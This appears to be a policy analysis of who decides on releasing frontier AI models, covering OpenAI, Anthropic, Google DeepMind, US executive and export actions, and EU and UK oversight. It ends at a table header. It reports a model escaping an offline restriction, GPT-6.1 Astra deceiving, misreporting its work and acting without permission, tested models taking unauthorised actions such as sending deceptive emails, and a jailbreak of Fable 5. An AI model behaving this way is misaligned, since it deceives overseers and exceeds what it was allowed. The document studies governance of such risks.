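On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added precautions. No committee could have circulated a report and voted within those few hours. Someone with the authority to stop the work can do so before the evidence is complete, and can restart it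 the next day if the alarm was false.

One person can also respond to evidence that nobody anticipated when setting the numerical criteria. OpenAI's capability thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In the company's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its own work, which none of those thresholds measures. A decision-maker could still refuse to release it. They can also weigh several dangers together, along with the benefits, and are less likely than a panel to agree that a system meets every condition for passing and still fail it.

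Responsibility is also easier to assign when one person decides. If five reviewers pass a model by three votes to two and it causes a disaster, each of the three can say that the others agreed, but a chief executive who signed the release can't. This helps only if outsiders can find out what the person decided and on what advice, and if somebody can impose consequences. The three companies' written rules differ a good deal on both points.

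### How OpenAI decides

Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI staff put the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews the report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper tests.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

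OpenAI's advisory group does not have to vote, because its chair makes any final decision it needs. If the five reviewers in the invented case formed this group and two of them flagged the model as dangerous, the chair could adopt that minority view as the group's recommendation. The chair could also overrule four reviewers who flagged the model.

At OpenAI, an advisory group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group. This makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for advice could be dangerous, but OpenAI does not limit the power to emergencies or to decisions that restrict a model. A safer rule would let one person stop a release at any time but require the group's written advice before anyone approves one.

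The chief executive answers to the board, which can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The framework does not require a release to wait for the committee or the board.

### Who has the last word at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 guide to legal compliance, covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for the rules on who decides on a release, which it does not change. OpenAI said when announcing it that the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

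In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite described in The Free Press Journal's August 2026 article *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the April 2025 rules are still the best guide to how it decides.

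Journalists sometimes report that the Safety and Security Committee has the final say, which seems to contradict those rules. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024. Later that year it announced that the committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. In a progress update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the advisory group makes recommendations to leadership and the committee oversees major releases.

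The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those agreements, the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

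The two accounts are therefore compatible. The chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the committee has the final say in that it can stop a release, though it does not have to approve each one. The agreements go further than the framework, because they give this power to the committee and the framework gives it only to the board as a whole. They are probably also more durable, because OpenAI can rewrite its own framework but made these commitments to public officials.

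The committee's weakness is that it relies largely on briefings from the people whose decisions it reviews. It can ask for more information, but its members must know what to request and do so before the model is released to millions of users.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic requires two people to decide, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft and the criticisms, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

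The two executives must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it, and have to approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

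Requiring two signatures can greatly reduce the chance that a dangerous model is approved. Suppose the chief executive and the officer must both approve a model, and each judges independently and as accurately as the reviewers in the invented case. Each would approve 30% of dangerous models, but only 9% would get both signatures. The two would also hold back 36% of safe models, compared with 20% for one person alone.

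This protection depends on the officer being willing to disagree with the chief executive. If the officer gives way in half the cases where only the chief executive wants to proceed, about 20% of dangerous models get through. Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the two disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve a model before it goes forward, but a chief executive who could replace the officer could in effect make the decision alone.

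The officer also has conflicting roles, because the same person approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic reduces the conflict by letting staff report breaches to another executive and by sending any complaint about the officer's conduct to at least one board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on possible breaches.

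Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for every release. It adds a separate analysis in between if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This schedule gives the experts time for a thorough report, but the full procedure, including internal criticism and notice to the board, may not coincide with a particular release. For some models that it uses only internally, Anthropic has to explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

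### Google DeepMind's forums and councils

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is much less specific about who decides. It sets main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and lower ones for significant but less severe harm, called Tracked Capability Levels. Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, test a new model against both. If the model reaches neither, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If it reaches either, staff develop protections and assess the remaining risk. For Critical Capability Levels, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable.

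A general release can then go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not identify this function. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating questions.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews and approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The council has no stated role in individual releases.

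The February 2025 version of the framework listed bodies that might approve Google's response when a model neared a threshold, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The current version uses general phrases instead. Without knowing who sits on the forum and how it settles disagreements, outsiders cannot tell whether Google has a designated decision-maker. The general wording may be reasonable, since a large company may have good reason to send different products to different reviewers, and names in a policy soon go out of date.

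| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the report, and staff who criticise it | Internal experts, and outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unidentified "governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves releases |
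| Role of the board | Can reverse a decision; its safety committee can halt a release | Receives the decision, the report and the criticisms | No stated role in individual releases |
| What employees can see | A summary of test results and the group's advice, on request | The full report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for most others | Not stated |

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

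OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Most of the published evidence comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and Mint adds that it used outside tools when that was unsafe.

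Jain described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful to a programmer who wants a job finished, but a persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. A score for persistence alone would have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, while a score for obedience alone would have favoured a model that gives up easily, so somebody had to decide how to weigh the two qualities. A decision-maker's judgement is most useful for choices like this.

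OpenAI could now turn that judgement into a rule for later models, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions on a fixed set of tasks. It has not published such a rate for GPT-6.1 Astra. The reports are consistent with deceptive behaviour rising from 1% to 2% of tasks, or from 10% to 20%. They also do not state the standard that the model failed to meet.

They also leave unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but under OpenAI's rules the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain may have been that delegate. The advisory group may have recommended against release, or staff may have withdrawn the model before the group considered it.

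The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons. The company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to drop a product. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong model. OpenAI also expects to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so it kept much of its investment. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would refuse a release if doing so left it without a competitive product.

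### Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon

Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and said only vetted cybersecurity experts would have access at first. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as writing that a release at this level of ability "requires a phased approach". Google also volunteered to give the US government early access.

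Google's main concern was that hackers might misuse the model. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that in early tests, Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information. The same ability helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so giving defenders early access was a sensible compromise between full release and refusal. Google planned to use the first testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before expanding access, but gave no date for a wider release.

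Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It covers misuse, the strength of the safeguards, tests by outside organisations and the risk of losing control of the model. At 217 pages, it gives far more evidence than OpenAI has published about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not necessarily make the decision easier to follow. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, and complains that some scores were impossible to interpret. In its shorter model card, Google states that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers cannot judge what that means without knowing the thresholds.

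Kavukcuoglu announced the restriction, but he may not have been the one who decided on it. Under Google's published rules, the Launch Review forum or a more senior body could have made the decision. The rules also let the governance function accept the remaining risk of a release to small groups of trusted testers without a full capability assessment, even if the model has reached a threshold. Argon's first release was roughly of this kind, although Google may well have completed the full assessment beforehand. A limited release is a reasonable way to gather evidence, as long as the company completes the full assessment before it widens access.

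### Advisers who depend on the person they advise

OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and every member of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. A member who often objects may therefore lose the position within months, without anyone having to give a reason.

Whom a company appoints can change the advice it receives, even if every adviser is honest. Suppose that a company can choose between two kinds of qualified expert. Cautious experts flag 80% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, while relaxed experts flag 60% and 10%. A panel of five cautious experts deciding by majority vote would miss 6% of dangerous models and block 16% of safe ones. A panel of five relaxed experts would miss 32% of dangerous models but block fewer than 1% of safe ones.

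A chief executive could gradually come to favour a more lenient panel of experts without intending to weaken the safety evaluation. False alarms cause delays that everyone in the company notices, while a false pass may do no visible harm for years, so the lenient experts would seem to have the better record.

The chief executive has some reason to choose good advisers, since he or she will take the blame for a disaster. Senior staff also know which colleagues understand the tests. OpenAI could keep most of these benefits by letting the leadership nominate advisers and the Safety and Security Committee confirm them, for a single term of about three years. The committee could choose the advisers' chair itself, since the chair can settle the group's view alone.

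Anthropic deals with part of the problem in another way, by sending internal criticisms to the board and the trust. The chief executive may ignore a critic but cannot keep the criticism from the directors. OpenAI commits to recording the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but not specifically to recording dissent within the group.

The leadership also controls the teams that produce the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reorganising a team need not weaken its work, but the quality of the advisory group's advice depends on the reports it receives, and outsiders could not easily establish whether one of the main teams behind those reports still existed.

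### Decisions without reasons

A decision-maker who overrules advice should have to explain why. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning and, for major releases, to publish the company's reasons for going ahead. But it does not specifically promise to disclose when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, or to record why. Employees can ask for the summary of the group's recommendation and compare it with the decision, which is a useful check, but OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

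The public usually learns even less. A safety document can contain hundreds of test results without showing which of them influenced the decision. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that when such a document does not connect its measurements to its conclusions, readers get a summary of the company's judgement with "only partial traceability to the decision record".

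Refusals are even harder to study than releases. OpenAI has promised to publish results for major deployments, but not for models it never deploys. This is unfortunate, because a refusal is the clearest evidence of a company's threshold for release. Other developers could have learned from the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI held its next model to the same standard.

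Some of the companies' newer rules are better. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is particularly valuable because it commits the company to a claim that later events can contradict.

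Decision-makers could also write down probabilities. Suppose a chief executive estimates, for each of 20 releases, a 5% chance that users will defeat the main safeguard within six months. If the estimates are right, this should happen about once. If it happens four times or more, the chief executive has probably been overconfident, since accurate estimates would produce that result less than 2% of the time. A company might need several years to make 20 such decisions, but it could learn sooner from smaller ones, such as updates to existing models.

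### A veto that nobody can check

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its power. CBS News, Rai and Mint do not mention the committee or the board in their accounts of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. The committee may have pressed for the refusal, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

A lack of known reversals is weak evidence of whether a committee is attentive. Suppose an attentive committee would reverse one release decision in 20. Over ten releases, it would still have a 60% chance of reversing none. A committee that approved everything without reading the reports would also reverse none, so ten releases without a reversal would do little to distinguish the two.

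A veto can also work without anyone using it. A chief executive who expects the committee to reject a model may delay it or strengthen the safeguards before asking for approval. In that case, a committee that has never reversed a decision might be the most effective kind. But the chief executive has to believe that the committee would act, and a committee that has never stopped anything gradually loses that credibility.

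OpenAI could make the veto easier to verify without exposing product plans. Once a year, it could publish how many major releases the committee reviewed before launch, how many it delayed or stopped, and how often the chief executive did not follow the advisory group's recommendation. It could share the details confidentially with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, since OpenAI's agreements with them include the committee's power to halt a release.

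## One accountable official in government

A government official can order a company to hold back a model, whereas the company's safety advisers can only try to persuade the chief executive or the board. Unlike developers, officials also see intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups. On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave one official a formal role in judging frontier models. Ten days later, a different official used export law to force two such models off the market.

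### The June order

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* two months after Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one set a review period of 90 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump pulled an earlier version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive. The final version allows up to 30 days for review.

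The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement.

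It is slightly unclear what the director determines. The sentence literally refers to the threshold, but most commentators take it to include the finding on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) shares this reading and objects that the same person then sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it.

The finding has few automatic consequences. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for approval before release. The NSA director therefore makes only a threshold finding about cyberattack ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help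 a novice make a biological weapon. The order does not assign anyone to make the safeguard finding, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed this limited approach. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he argues that 30 days lets companies take part without delaying a release, because they can run the review alongside their other preparations. He also expected the review to apply only to models with a significant increase in cyber ability. The government's role would have been modest if it had used only the powers in this order.

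### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

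Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

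Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

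The letter cited laws but did not explain what was wrong with the models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department declined to comment at the time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models. Three of them, including a rival's model and one with openly available weights, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other laboratories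 could check it by running the same prompts.

Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases. A calculation supports this. If 1,000 people try to bypass a model's safeguards, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a minor bypass, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 86%. A widely used model attracts far more attempts, so an official needs some measure of how serious a bypass is.

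Anthropic has proposed four criteria for rating a bypass: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so officials would do well to test the scale themselves before relying on it.

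### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Clearing Mythos 5 first makes some sense if the aim was to control who used the models, since its users were known organisations.

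On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. A dispute over one jailbreak thus gave the government a continuing say over Anthropic's future models.

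Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model.

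In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A department spokesman added that officials had protected security while keeping America ahead in AI. Neither said what evidence made the models unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

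The two offices cited no legal power to compel OpenAI. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, was below the Critical threshold for cyberattacks under OpenAI's rules. It had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack without human help.

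OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Altman wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as TechCentral reported, but he did not object to the testing.

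CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had approved the model, and OpenAI released it two days later. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

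The official was right about the law, but few companies in OpenAI's position would have felt able to refuse the request. Lutnick had just forced a competitor, Anthropic, to withdraw its best models, and he reportedly wanted the government to approve GPT-5.6 before its release. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it thought further testing was reasonable.

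An informal request also blurs responsibility. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's tests, and the government could have replied that the company made the decision. Similarly, in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra and had not asked for changes. The Next Web objected that this was weak reassurance, because the release did not need the government's approval.

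### The unpublished framework

The June order called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but that the White House did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

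According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Without those definitions, the numerical test the order asked for may decide very little. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. This last rule is valuable because a company can otherwise use a powerful model internally long before anyone outside has tested it.

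The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This spares smaller companies the cost of a review. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Nolan adds that developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

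Several officials carry out the review, rather than a single office. The order has the NSA director decide which models are covered, but an outsider cannot tell who would decide that a covered model's safeguards were too weak, or who would ask the company to wait. The NSA seems to want a larger role. In August, a senior official there said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Sacks had expected the review to cover only a few.

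### What an official can add

The best argument for a government decision-maker is that some of the relevant evidence is secret. A developer can estimate how much its model would help an attacker, but an intelligence agency knows more about how many attackers there are.

In the made-up weapons estimate from the case for letting a number decide, a model raised one group's chance of completing a weapon from 0.24% to about 1.8%. If only two groups were trying independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from 0.5% to 4%. With 50 groups, it would rise from 11% to 61%. The model and its test scores are the same in both cases, so a developer who did not know the number of groups could badly misjudge the danger.

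Officials also have authority that companies lack. A decision about how much risk the public should bear affects people who never agreed to use a company's products, and elected leaders answer to at least some of those people. These leaders can also apply the same rule to every company, so a careful developer does not have to fear losing customers to a reckless one. A government can also repair its own systems during a review. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, so a few weeks' warning could make a model less dangerous when it is released.

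A columnist at Semafor argues that this head start is the framework's real purpose, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, some secrecy is justified because the government would learn new ways to attack as well as defend. But an agency that wants to use a model's hacking abilities may also have reasons to keep them from others for longer than safety requires.

These gains were hard to see in June. The published evidence about Fable 5 came from a technology company, and the best-documented result of the intervention was a classifier that blocked one technique. The intelligence behind Lutnick's letter may have been stronger than the Amazon report, but nobody outside the government can know.

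### Secret criteria

Developers cannot plan for a threshold that is kept secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public never had the usual chance to comment on the criteria. Secrecy also removes much of the protection that a threshold fixed in advance is supposed to give, because an official under pressure could raise it from 50 solved tasks to 60 without outsiders noticing.

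The tasks in the test have to stay secret, partly because they might teach attackers something, but the government can still publish the rule. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have worked this way for decades. The government publishes limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies can work out their obligations, but it keeps its methods of assessment classified. For AI, the public limit might be the ability to take over a fully updated computer without human help.

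As a further check, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the classified standard before government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities. They depend on the Department of Defense rather than AI developers for money, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure. Even so, a second assessment by people who did not set the threshold would be a clear improvement.

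The choice of trusted partners needs criteria too. The June order gives none, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Early access to a powerful model lets a bank or hospital repair its systems before attackers can use the same model, and gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Officials who choose the partners should therefore publish the qualifications for early access.

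### Political pressure

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration when Lutnick's letter arrived. It had sought limits on the military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it was in conflict with.

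The government's treatment of the two companies looks unequal, since Anthropic received a legal order with penalties and OpenAI received a request, but their situations also differed. Anthropic's models were already in use when the government learned of the jailbreak, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6. The government acted against Anthropic after a report from Amazon and lifted the controls in under three weeks. These facts don't rule out a political motive, but they can explain what happened without retaliation.

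Personal relations may still have affected the outcome. Sources told Wingrove and Metz that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background during the talks, and that this reduced friction.

Published criteria would protect officials as well as companies. If Lutnick could have shown that Fable 5 exceeded a limit that applied to everyone, he could have answered accusations of favouritism much more easily. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argues that the US has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. They argue persuasively that an informal system can be stricter than a formal one, because applicants for a written licence at least know what they have to prove.

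### Few ways to appeal

The June order creates no rights enforceable against the government and provides no appeal against a finding that a model is covered. Because participation is voluntary, a company can in theory respond by leaving the process. A company that receives an informal request is in a weaker position, because there may be no official decision for a court to review.

Export controls are formal decisions that can be challenged in court. One of Anthropic's customers, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged Lutnick's directive, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual judicial review of agencies, so challengers have to rely on narrower arguments such as this one. A court would also rarely finish such a case within the 18 days that the controls lasted.

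A fast internal appeal would suit these decisions better. The official could give written reasons within two days, classified if necessary, and a second official who had no part in the original decision could review them within a week. In June, this could have been done while Fable 5 stayed off the market.

Foreign users have even less recourse. Lutnick's letter cut off customers around the world, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch".

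### Brussels and London

The European Commission has stronger formal powers than any US official, but it uses them later. It can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, though the developer can contest the designation and ask for a reassessment after six months. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models already on the market if a developer's documents are insufficient or a majority of the EU's scientific panel sends it an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, but the AI Act requires it to state its reasons.

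If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's highest court can review the fine.

This process addresses several faults of the American one, because the powers and grounds for action are public and a company can challenge the result. But it is slower. A model that can break into well-defended computers could do serious damage within days of its release, before the Commission had finished asking for documents. Responsibility is also less personal than in the US, because the commissioners act as a body, their staff in the AI Office do most of the work, and no single person is named on the decision.

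The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not approve them. It depends on developers to give it access, usually before release. In July it found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions, such as sending deceptive emails, against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. It could publish this finding but had no power to restrict either model.

The US government can also interfere with the institute's access to models. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without the institute having tested them.

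A senior US official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that it had been US policy for every new frontier model. That explains why the US wanted to go first, but a close ally could have tested the models at the same time. If the US review takes up all the time before a release, the public loses an independent check for no benefit.

### What states leave to developers

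US state laws regulate how developers make safety decisions but leave the decisions to them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer sets and applies its own thresholds and decides whether to release the model.

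New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and also requires independent audits from 2028.

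| | Who makes the threshold finding | Who makes the safeguard finding | Who can stop a release |
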